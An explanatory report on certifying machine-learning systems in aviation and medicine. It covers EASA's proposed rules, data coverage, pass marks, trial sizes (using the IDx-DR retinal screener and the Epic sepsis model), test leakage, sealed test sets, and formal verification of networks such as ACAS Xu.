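EASA published a proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, applying this framework to each aviation domain's regulations. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal, but no second one, among the agency's recent work. That same month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward domain-specific requirements.

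The joint industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, from EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, would give makers an agreed way to carry out learning assurance. As of early December 2026 it is unpublished, and the web page for the working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. When the two bodies presented their plans in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the target was June 2026 and the first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The draft at that time covered only models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in use, up to level C for aircraft.

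EASA is also revising its guidance. A proposed third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and Level 3 systems. Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications case by case through special conditions, so an applicant has to negotiate some of the requirements.

### Checking that the data cover the domain

Data are complete if they include every part of the domain, and representative if conditions appear in them as often as in real use. EASA's simplest check of completeness is to divide each condition into bands and count the examples in every combination. For the retinal screener, four age bands, three pupil sizes, three degrees of clouding in the lens, three levels of pigment at the back of the eye, five grades of disease and two levels of staff experience would make 1,080 combinations. The IDx-DR trial had usable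 results from 819 patients, so a trial of that size would leave at least 261 combinations empty. Some of these may never occur in patients, and specialists have to decide which of the others matter.

To check that the data represent the operating domain, an assessor can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of a simple quantity, such as image brightness, in the data with its distribution in use. EASA cautions that this may be inadequate for images, since nobody can list everything that varies in a photograph. One alternative is to train a second program to tell whether a set of images comes from the domain. Another is to compress the data into two or three dimensions, plot them and look for gaps.

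EASA oversaw a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out how well these methods work. The MLEAP consortium, made up of an Airbus subsidiary, France's national testing laboratory and a software company, tried methods on collision-avoidance tables, images and recordings of speech. In its final report (2024), the consortium called the results encouraging overall, though the speech experiments yielded nothing helpful. It had identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. Experts also had to interpret every method's results carefully. The underlying difficulty is that measuring either property objectively requires knowing the full range and frequency of what happens in use, which is usually what the assessor is trying to find out.

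The consortium also found that the two properties conflict. A model needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them, but adding these makes the data less like real use. In a test set, an assessor can largely avoid this problem by measuring performance on each group separately and weighting each result by the group's share of cases in clinics.

Suppose the screener catches 90% of cases in patients with clear lenses and 70% in patients with clouded ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give 80%, below the pass mark of 85%. If only 10% of the cases in clinics have clouded lenses, the weighted average is 88% and the screener passes. At 30% it is 84% and the screener fails. The result therefore depends on how common clouded lenses are among clinic cases, which somebody has to measure in clinics because it cannot be learned from the test set. The 70% detection rate for patients with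 clouded lenses also deserves attention, whatever the average.

### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark should depend on how often people will use the system, how much harm an error does, and how well people manage without it. Suppose clinics screen $N$ patients a year, a share $p$ of them has the disease, and a missed case leads to serious loss of sight with probability $h$. If health authorities will accept at most $H$ such losses a year, the sensitivity has to satisfy

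$$S \ge 1 - \frac{H}{Nph}.$$

The following figures are invented but plausible. If the software assesses 100,000 patients a year, 10% of them have the disease, and each missed case has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, then a limit of 30 serious harms a year means the software must detect at least 85% of cases. At that level it misses 1,500 of the 10,000 cases each year.

The value of $h$ is the hardest to estimate, partly because it depends on the next screening. If 80% of missed patients return the following year and the software catches 85% of those, about a third of the missed cases stay missed. If the software overlooks the same eyes every time, all of the missed cases stay missed. The true share is probably in between, since the disease becomes easier to see as it progresses.

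Doubling the number of patients to 200,000 while keeping the limit at 30 would raise the pass mark to 92.5%. That would be perverse if the extra patients would otherwise go unscreened, so the calculation needs a comparison with current practice. Suppose half of all patients in a region now attend a specialist examination that catches 95% of cases. It finds 47.5% of the disease. A screener that catches only 85% of cases but reaches 90% of patients in their usual clinic would find 76.5%. In a region where 90% of patients already attend the specialist, however, current practice finds 85.5%, so replacing it with the same screener would reduce detection. A replacement with the same reach would need a sensitivity of 95% just to match current practice.

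The specificity mark depends mainly on how many specialists are available. At 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, 100,000 screenings produce 8,500 correct referrals and 15,750 false ones. If the region has only 20,000 appointments, the specificity has to be at least 87%. The maker can usually increase specificity by raising the software's threshold for referral, but the software then misses more cases, so the sensitivity and specificity marks have to be set together.

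Error rates per use can mislead when a system makes many decisions. A cockpit program that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in a million decisions will make an error about every 28 hours on average. A pass mark set per flight hour is more useful for such a system, especially because errors tend to cluster in time.

An average also doesn't show which errors the system makes. The MLEAP consortium asks what 95% accuracy means if we don't know how the other 5% of outcomes are distributed. For the screener, missing an advanced case is far worse than missing one that has just crossed the threshold, so advanced disease needs its own pass mark.

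The rules for counting patients can matter as much as the pass mark. IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.4% leaves out the ten patients with the disease who never got a usable result. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity to 83.2%, which is below the pass mark. If the clinic refers every patient without a usable result, it is fairer to count the ten as caught, which raises sensitivity to 88%. The 28 healthy patients without a result then count as false referrals, and specificity falls from 89.5% to 85.7%. Either rule can be defended, but a maker who waits to see the results before choosing a rule can pick one that gives a pass.

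### A specification for the retinal screener

The limits and pass marks below are illustrative, and a real maker would have to justify each one.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell clinic staff whether a patient should see an eye specialist about diabetic retinopathy |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Excluded | Pregnant patients; anyone with sudden changes in vision or earlier retinal surgery; anyone who would otherwise attend a specialist eye examination |
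| Inputs | Two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula, from one named camera model |
| Environment | Primary-care clinics, in a dimmed room unless staff have used pupil-widening drops |
| Users | Clinic staff with four hours' training in eye photography and no earlier experience |
| Outputs | Refer; no referral, screen again in twelve months; photographs too poor to judge |
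| Human's role | A clinician reads the message and arranges any referral, and may also refer a patient whom the software has cleared |
| Outside the domain | The software rejects other cameras, missing views and poor photographs. Staff check age, history and symptoms. After two failed attempts, the clinic refers the patient |
| Ground truth | The majority grade of three expert readers who have not seen the software's message. Disease means more than mild retinopathy, or swelling of the macula |
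| Pass marks | Sensitivity of 85%; specificity of 82.5%; sensitivity of 95% for disease that threatens sight; a usable result for 90% of eligible patients |
| Counting | One result per patient, based on the worse eye. Patients without a usable result count as referred |
| Test sample | Consecutive eligible patients at ordinary clinics, plus extra patients with clouded lenses, weighted to match their frequency in clinics |
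| Version | One numbered software version, frozen before the trial |

The test plan would add how many patients the trial needs to show that the screener reaches these marks.

### Domains that are too vague or too tight

Suppose the maker replaced the rows on inputs, environment and users with "good-quality retinal photographs". One assessor might test only the sharpest images, while another might test whatever a busy clinic produced. They could reach opposite verdicts on the same software, and after a missed case the maker could always reply that the photograph wasn't good enough. An easy way to detect this fault is to have two people use the specification to sort the same hundred real cases into those inside the domain and those outside. If they often disagree, the wording is too vague to test.

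A domain that is too tight is harder to spot, because the trial goes well. A maker might exclude patients over 75, small pupils, clouded lenses, dark photographs and inexperienced staff. Each exclusion sounds reasonable, but if each independently removes 10% of cases, only 59% remain. Clinics then either turn away about four in ten patients or use the software on them without evidence that it works for them.

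EASA's method lets an applicant make the component's domain narrower than the system's, and suggests that the applicant could stop refining the domain once the model meets its performance requirements. An applicant under pressure could therefore keep narrowing the domain until the model passes. The screener's specification guards against this by requiring a usable result for 90% of eligible patients and by requiring tests on consecutive patients, so the maker cannot select the easy ones. The maker could still shrink the group that counts as eligible, so an assessor can ask what share of all diabetic patients in an ordinary clinic the screener would serve.

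Some narrowing of the operating domain is justified. If the model fails on clouded lenses, excluding them is safer than relying on its output, provided the software or the staff can recognise a clouded lens and the patient can be examined elsewhere.

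## Testing before approval: how much evidence is enough

The retinal screener's specification sets a pass mark of 85% sensitivity. A trial can only estimate sensitivity, because it covers far fewer patients than clinics will eventually screen, so a system whose true sensitivity is below 85% could pass by chance. The test plan therefore has to state how many cases the trial needs and how high the measured sensitivity must be to make a lucky pass unlikely.

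### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, and the uses are independent of each other. The chance of $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, a tester rules out any value of $p$ that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains, the 95% upper limit, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

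*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this rule when some were reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients has ruled out only death rates above about 3%.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with at most one. The maker has to choose between these plans before testing starts. If it runs 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,740 only after seeing one failure, a system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has nearly an 8% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

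The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that testers can easily violate. In a side study for IDx-DR, operators took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 patients. According to Innolitics, the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. That is good evidence of consistency, but as a test of accuracy it is closer to 24 cases than to 240, because if the software misjudges a patient once, it will probably do so all ten times. The FDA lets makers of retinal software treat several samples from one patient as independent only if they justify doing so.

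Test results count only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. A maker that fixes a fault after 2,000 clean trials therefore has to start counting again, unless it can justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence.

### One failure in a billion hours

For the most critical functions in aviation, the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 units.

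*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Merely waiting for the first failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000.

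They also considered three ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and use the trend to predict the reliability of the final version. In data from an earlier experiment, removing six faults from a program brought its failure rate below 1 in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

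Another way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that handles one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 months. It would save little time for a flight-control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Someone also has to determine whether each answer was right.

The third is to run several separately written programs and compare their answers. If two programs each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and only a test long enough to observe joint failures could show that their programs fail independently. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs would probably share many mistakes too.

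More recent work tries to make better use of limited evidence. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine learning components, still treats proof by mileage as impractical for rare catastrophic failures of self-driving cars. It assigns a separate failure probability to each kind of situation and uses Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a stated degree of confidence and updates it as evidence arrives. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies Bayesian reasoning to vehicles that move to a new operating domain. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain count for as much as about 120 in the new one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, adding the old evidence raises confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%. However, the calculation started from 80% confidence before any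 scenarios were counted, so most of the final figure comes from the starting assumption.

This makes Bayesian methods useful for modest targets, where test results can outweigh a poor starting assumption. Test results cannot do this for a target of one failure in a billion hours, so the assessor would be relying almost entirely on expert judgement. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warned that expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents are sufficiently improbable. An applicant with a target this strict needs another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof, or a design in which a simple, well-understood backup limits the harm the learned component can do.

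### How many patients the retinal screener needs

The retinal screener has a much easier target, but it will make some mistakes, so its trial needs a different formula. Let $S_0$ be the pass mark and $S_1$ the sensitivity that the maker believes the screener really has. The trial should give a screener at the pass mark only a 5% chance of passing, and a screener at $S_1$ an 80% chance. By the normal approximation, the number of patients with the disease must be at least

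$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{S_0(1-S_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{S_1(1-S_1)}}{S_1 - S_0}\right)^2 .$$

With $S_0 = 0.85$ and $S_1 = 0.90$, this gives 283 patients with the disease. If one patient in ten has it, clinics have to screen about 2,830. To pass, the screener must catch at least 251 of the 283 cases, or 88.7%. An observed sensitivity of 86% would fail, because a screener whose true sensitivity is below 85% could easily produce it.

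The size of the trial depends heavily on how far the screener exceeds the mark.

| True sensitivity | Patients with the disease | Patients screened, if 10% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1,894 | 18,940 |
| 90% | 283 | 2,830 |
| 95% | 60 | 600 |

A maker with a barely adequate product therefore faces a very expensive trial, and may find it cheaper to improve the product. The maker may also be tempted to ask for a lower pass mark.

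The specification sets a separate threshold of 95% for detecting sight-threatening disease, and this requirement needs the most patients. If the screener truly catches 98% of such cases, the trial needs about 252 of them. In the IDx-DR trial, about one case in five was that serious. At the same proportion, clinics would have to screen roughly 13,000 patients unless they recruited people at higher risk.

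### When every subgroup must pass

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that an average can hide poor performance in one group. A regulator might therefore require the screener to pass separately in each of five age groups.

Dividing the original 283 cases among the five groups would leave about 57 in each. A screener with a true sensitivity of 90% in every group would have about a 24% chance of passing in any given group, and less than one chance in a thousand of passing in all five. Giving each group its own 283 cases would raise the chance of passing in all five only to 33%, since $0.8^5 = 0.33$. For an 80% chance overall, each group needs 485 cases, or 2,425 in total. Finding that many would require about 24,250 patients if the groups are equally large. If one group makes up only 5% of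 the clinics' patients and the clinics take everyone who comes, they would have to screen about 97,000 people to find enough cases in that group.

Setting a lower floor for each group requires far fewer cases. Suppose the maker has to show that the screener's sensitivity is above 85% overall and above 75% in every group. Each group then needs only about 67 cases, or 335 in total, little more than the original trial. The regulator would not detect a group in which sensitivity was 83%, but would probably detect one in which the screener was failing badly. This seems a better use of patients and money than a requirement so expensive that makers avoid it by excluding groups from the operating domain.

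The opposite rule, letting the maker advertise any group in which the screener passes, makes it easier to pass by chance. If the true sensitivity were exactly 85% in all five groups, the screener would have a 23% chance of passing in at least one.

### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR. From January to July 2017, ten primary-care clinics in the United States enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff took the photographs for the software. A certified photographer then widened the patient's pupils and photographed the same eyes in stereo with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers graded the photographer's images without seeing the software's result.

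The planners assumed the trial's pass marks of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity when they calculated its size, but the formal statistical test was only whether the results ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Putting 75% and 85% into the formula above, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing and an 85% chance of rightly passing, gives 149 cases, the number planned.

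The software caught 173 of 198 cases. After a small statistical adjustment, its estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial gave strong evidence that sensitivity was above 75%, but it did not rule out a sensitivity as low as 83%. To rule out 85% by the trial's standard, the software would have needed to catch about 179 cases. The adjusted specificity was 90.7%, and its entire interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, was above the higher mark.

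A floor of 75% is defensible because Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by examination. But readers who see "exceeded 85%" on a product sheet would probably take it as a guarantee, and the trial was too small to support one. An assessor should publish the confidence interval next to the pass mark and state which value the trial had to rule out.

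The clinics also recruited 319 patients because their high blood sugar made disease more likely. This was a sensible way to find enough cases, and 24% of the analysed patients had the disease. But these recruits may have had more advanced disease than ordinary patients, and the software caught 37 of the 38 cases that threatened sight. Its sensitivity could therefore be somewhat lower in an ordinary clinic. The planned analysis corrected specificity for this recruitment but not sensitivity. It found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, but with only 25 missed cases it could have failed to detect a moderate effect.

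Of the 892 patients who completed the procedures, 73 are missing from the main result. Abràmoff and colleagues report that 40 of them had no complete expert grading and that the software rejected the photographs of the other 33. The FDA's summary gives these counts as 35 and 38. If the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded patients, its sensitivity would fall to 80.7%, and the lower end of the confidence interval, 76.7%, would still be above 75%.

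Nearly half of the 73 missing patients had clouded lenses or lenses that could not be graded, compared with a tenth of those analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but 34 of the missing patients (47%) were Black, compared with 231 of the 819 analysed (28%), a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The headline figures are therefore less informative about patients who are hard to photograph, who may be more common at some clinics than others.

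Later trials have used different passing thresholds for the same task. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists thresholds of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity for a competing screener cleared in 2022. The screener reached 93.0% and 91.4% in a study of 531 people. Because the thresholds differ, a clinic comparing the two products should look at the results and the patients in each trial, not just at whether each product passed.

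### The Epic sepsis model

Ten clinics are a reasonable sample of places, but many medical models have had far less testing outside the organisations that built them. The best-known example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

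Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, a quantity called the area under the curve (AUC). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

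Much of the gap came from different definitions of a sepsis case. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its start by when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to official definitions and excluded scores the tool produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But that definition was of little use to a hospital, because a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics doesn't need the warning.

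These figures describe the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. These results broadly support Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 were still using the old one.

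The variation between sites remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its alert threshold from elsewhere could miss many more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts. With alerts set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that period, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at one site and 30% at another. Hospitals considering the model should include those patients when estimating how many cases it will catch.

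A simple formula shows why a larger trial at one site cannot replace tests at new ones. Suppose sensitivity varies between clinics with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a trial includes $n$ cases spread evenly over $k$ clinics. The standard error of the estimated average sensitivity $S$ is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{S(1-S)}{n}}.$$

If average sensitivity $S$ is 90% and its standard deviation between clinics $\tau$ is 5 percentage points, a trial with 283 cases at one clinic estimates $S$ with a standard error of 5.3 points. Ten times as many cases at the same clinic would reduce the error only to 5.0 points, while spreading the original 283 over ten clinics would reduce it to 2.4. Each clinic also needs to know the sensitivity for its own patients, not the average. When a product is tuned locally, every tuned copy is in effect a different version, so an assessor could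 certify the tuning procedure and require each hospital to run a short test before it turns on the alerts.

### Leaks and repeated tests

A test score is misleading if information about the answers has reached the model, a fault known as leakage. The obvious case is a test photograph that was also in the training data. Leakage can also occur when the maker puts a photograph of a patient's left eye in the training set and one of the right eye in the test set. The two eyes usually have similar disease, so the model can do well partly by recognising the patient. Suppose a fifth of the test cases have leaked in this way, and the screener catches 99% of those but only 82% of new ones. It will score 85.4% and appear to meet the mark. The maker can prevent this by dividing the data by patient, and preferably also by clinic, before doing anything else with it.

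Answers can also leak through the model's inputs. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent ability to predict came from what doctors already suspected. An assessor can check for this by asking whether each input would already exist when a warning would be useful.

Test data can also leak slowly through repeated testing. A maker might build 20 versions of the screener, all with a true sensitivity of exactly 85%, and test each on the same 283 cases. If the versions' errors were independent, the best version would score about 89% by chance, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. In practice the versions share many errors, which reduces the problem. But the maker may also study the missed cases and adjust the next version to catch them, and the score then rises faster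 than the screener's performance on new patients.

Limiting the number of attempts solves most of this problem. If the maker may try five times, the assessor can allow a 1% chance of wrongly passing the model each time, which keeps the total chance within 5%. Each trial then needs 470 cases instead of 283. This works even if the maker changes the model between attempts, provided the maker learns only that the model failed. If the maker also receives the score or the missed photographs, it can start fitting the model to the test, and the assessor needs new cases.

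### Doubtful ground truth

Small errors in the reference diagnoses can make a good system fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have retinopathy, and the expert readers find all of them but also label 2% of the healthy patients as diseased, for a total of 118 reported cases. A perfect screener would catch only the 100 real cases and score 84.7%, just below the pass mark. A worse screener that had learned to repeat the readers' errors could score higher.

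Better references can also reveal cases that expert readers miss. In the IDx-DR trial, a scan that measures the thickness of the retina found 19 patients with swelling at the centre of the macula. The expert readers identified only six of them from photographs, while the software flagged 16 for referral. Including the scan results lowered the software's estimated sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9%. In an earlier laboratory test of an almost identical system, sensitivity was 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the laboratory test's reference, which was based on the same ordinary photographs that the software received.

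Sepsis has no agreed reference standard. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, which is common in research, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. The AUC also depends on the unit of scoring. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the same model's AUC was 0.90 when each hospital visit counted once and 0.76 when each risk score counted separately. The test plan should therefore fix the definition, the timing and the unit of scoring in advance.

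A model in use can alter the reference labels used to test it. The research definition of sepsis counts a patient as having a suspected infection when a doctor has taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models, which is reassuring, but those hospitals had already been using the first model's alerts. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its scores.

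### Tests without the users

A silent test cannot show what people will do with the results. In the four health systems, staff would have had to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Nurses might check the first few carefully and dismiss the rest, and no measure of how well the model ranks patients would detect that. A maker should therefore run a silent test first to measure accuracy, and then a trial in which staff see the alerts.

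The IDx-DR trial included the people taking the photographs. Only 65% of patients had usable photographs at the first attempt, and 24% needed eye drops. A test on stored photographs would have missed these difficulties, along with the patients whose photographs were never good enough to store. However, the trial did not measure whether the patients whom the software flagged went to a specialist, or whether anyone kept their sight as a result. Trials of such outcomes are still rare for medical AI.

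### Who should hold the sealed test set

A sealed test set is one that the maker cannot see until the assessor has finished. IDx paid for its own trial, but it hired an outside firm to lock the software before the trial began. The firm kept the images and results in escrow and denied IDx access to them until the final data were complete. The software ran on a server, so the firm also had to take over its maintenance. Otherwise, IDx engineers could have seen the images while fixing a fault. A different contractor managed the data and monitored the clinics, and the statisticians did not see the software's results during the trial.

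This is a good model for a single large trial. The photographs were also taken after the firm locked the software, so unlike those in a stored test set, they could not have leaked into its training. A stored set is much cheaper to reuse and lets a regulator compare several products on the same patients. A public body or an independent laboratory should hold it and charge a fee that does not depend on the result. The maker would send its software to the holder, so that the maker never sees the photographs.

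The holder should record every attempt, including failed ones, and tell the maker only "pass" or "fail" until it has no attempts left. The holder can then publish the full results, with confidence intervals and figures for each group. Makers will sometimes have good reason to dispute a diagnosis, so they need a way to appeal, but an independent reader should examine the disputed photographs for them. The holder also has to replace the cases from time to time, because some will eventually leak and clinics will buy new cameras.

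## Mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. For example, engineers can prove that a collision-avoidance network never reports the way as clear when another aircraft is within a stated distance and flying straight towards it. Three thousand tests without a failure support a claim about the average failure rate, but the next input may still fail. Proofs are most attractive for targets like one failure in a billion hours, which testing cannot demonstrate.

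Researchers often call a proved bound on a model's behaviour a certificate. A computer program produces this mathematical certificate for one exact set of weights, and it holds whether or not the proved property is useful. An assessor can use it as evidence for a regulatory certificate, which covers the whole product, but first has to check that the proved property is the one the requirement calls for.

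### Proving a property of ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while the 45 networks that imitate it take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that could prove properties of these networks.

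A network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft ($\rho$), its direction ($\theta$), its heading relative to one's own ($\psi$), and the speeds of the two aircraft. It calculates a score for each of the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the properties concerns another aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching. In feet, radians and feet per second, the region is

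$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

and for every input in it, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

The program tries to find a counterexample, an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. This is difficult because the network has 300 hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$. If $z$ is positive, the unit is active and outputs $z$. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the program has fixed which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method called linear programming can determine whether any input satisfies them. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible combinations of states, or about $2 \times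 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one.

A toy network shows how a program can avoid most of this work. Suppose it has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two units that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and an output $y$ that is their sum. The property to prove is $y \le 1$. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, but adding these bounds gives only $y \le 2$, so the program splits the problem on the first unit. If that unit is active, $x$ is positive, so the second unit outputs zero and $y = x \le 1$. If it is inactive, $x$ is zero or negative, so $y = -x \le 1$. Fixing the first unit also fixes the second, so these two checks cover all of the infinitely many inputs.

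The same thing happens in the real networks. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough for the bounds to determine the state of all the others. Their program proved the head-on property for 42 networks in just under eight hours in total, using 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network.

The program also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network should have advised either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but it did neither. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The engineers decided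 that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the requirement needed correcting.

The regions in such proofs can be very small. The head-on region makes up about one forty-millionth, by volume, of the range of distances, angles and speeds that Katz and colleagues used for their broadest property. Tests spread evenly over that range would almost never land in the region, so a proof is useful there, but it does not cover the rest of the range. Two aircraft in this region would meet in less than a second, so the property checks that the network recognises an obvious threat, but is weak evidence that following its advice would prevent a collision. Developers of an earlier system had tested whether its advice prevented collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulation cannot rule out bad advice on untested inputs, but it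 includes the aircraft's movements after the advice, which these proofs leave out.

### What current tools can verify

Verification has become much faster since 2017. In an annual competition, research teams run their tools on the same problems with equally priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. The 186 include five cases that the 2017 program had failed to finish.

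The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had the following results on some of the other problems.

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying small photographs into 100 types | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
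| VGGNet16, classifying larger photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 cases allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's units can barely vary. The transformers are less than a thousandth of its size and were harder to verify, partly because they combine their inputs in more complicated ways. Chatbots use the same general design as these transformers, with billions of parameters. In the competition's language problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the classifier that sorts these lists, which has about 4,000 parameters. The proofs cover a range for each number, set to include some known rewordings, and a new rewording may fall outside these ranges.

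The aircraft-parts problem is closer to what a certifier needs. Collins Aerospace contributed it as a realistic example for future avionics. One kind of property sets an expected range for a part's estimated life when the sensor readings are within given limits. Another requires the estimate to move in a consistent direction as certain readings change. Engineers can write such properties without knowing the exact answer for every input. Seven of the tools settled all 62 cases.

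Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained specifically to make proofs possible, classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the answer would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The maker of a medical product would have to weigh such a loss of accuracy, which affects every patient, against protection from small changes that may rarely occur.

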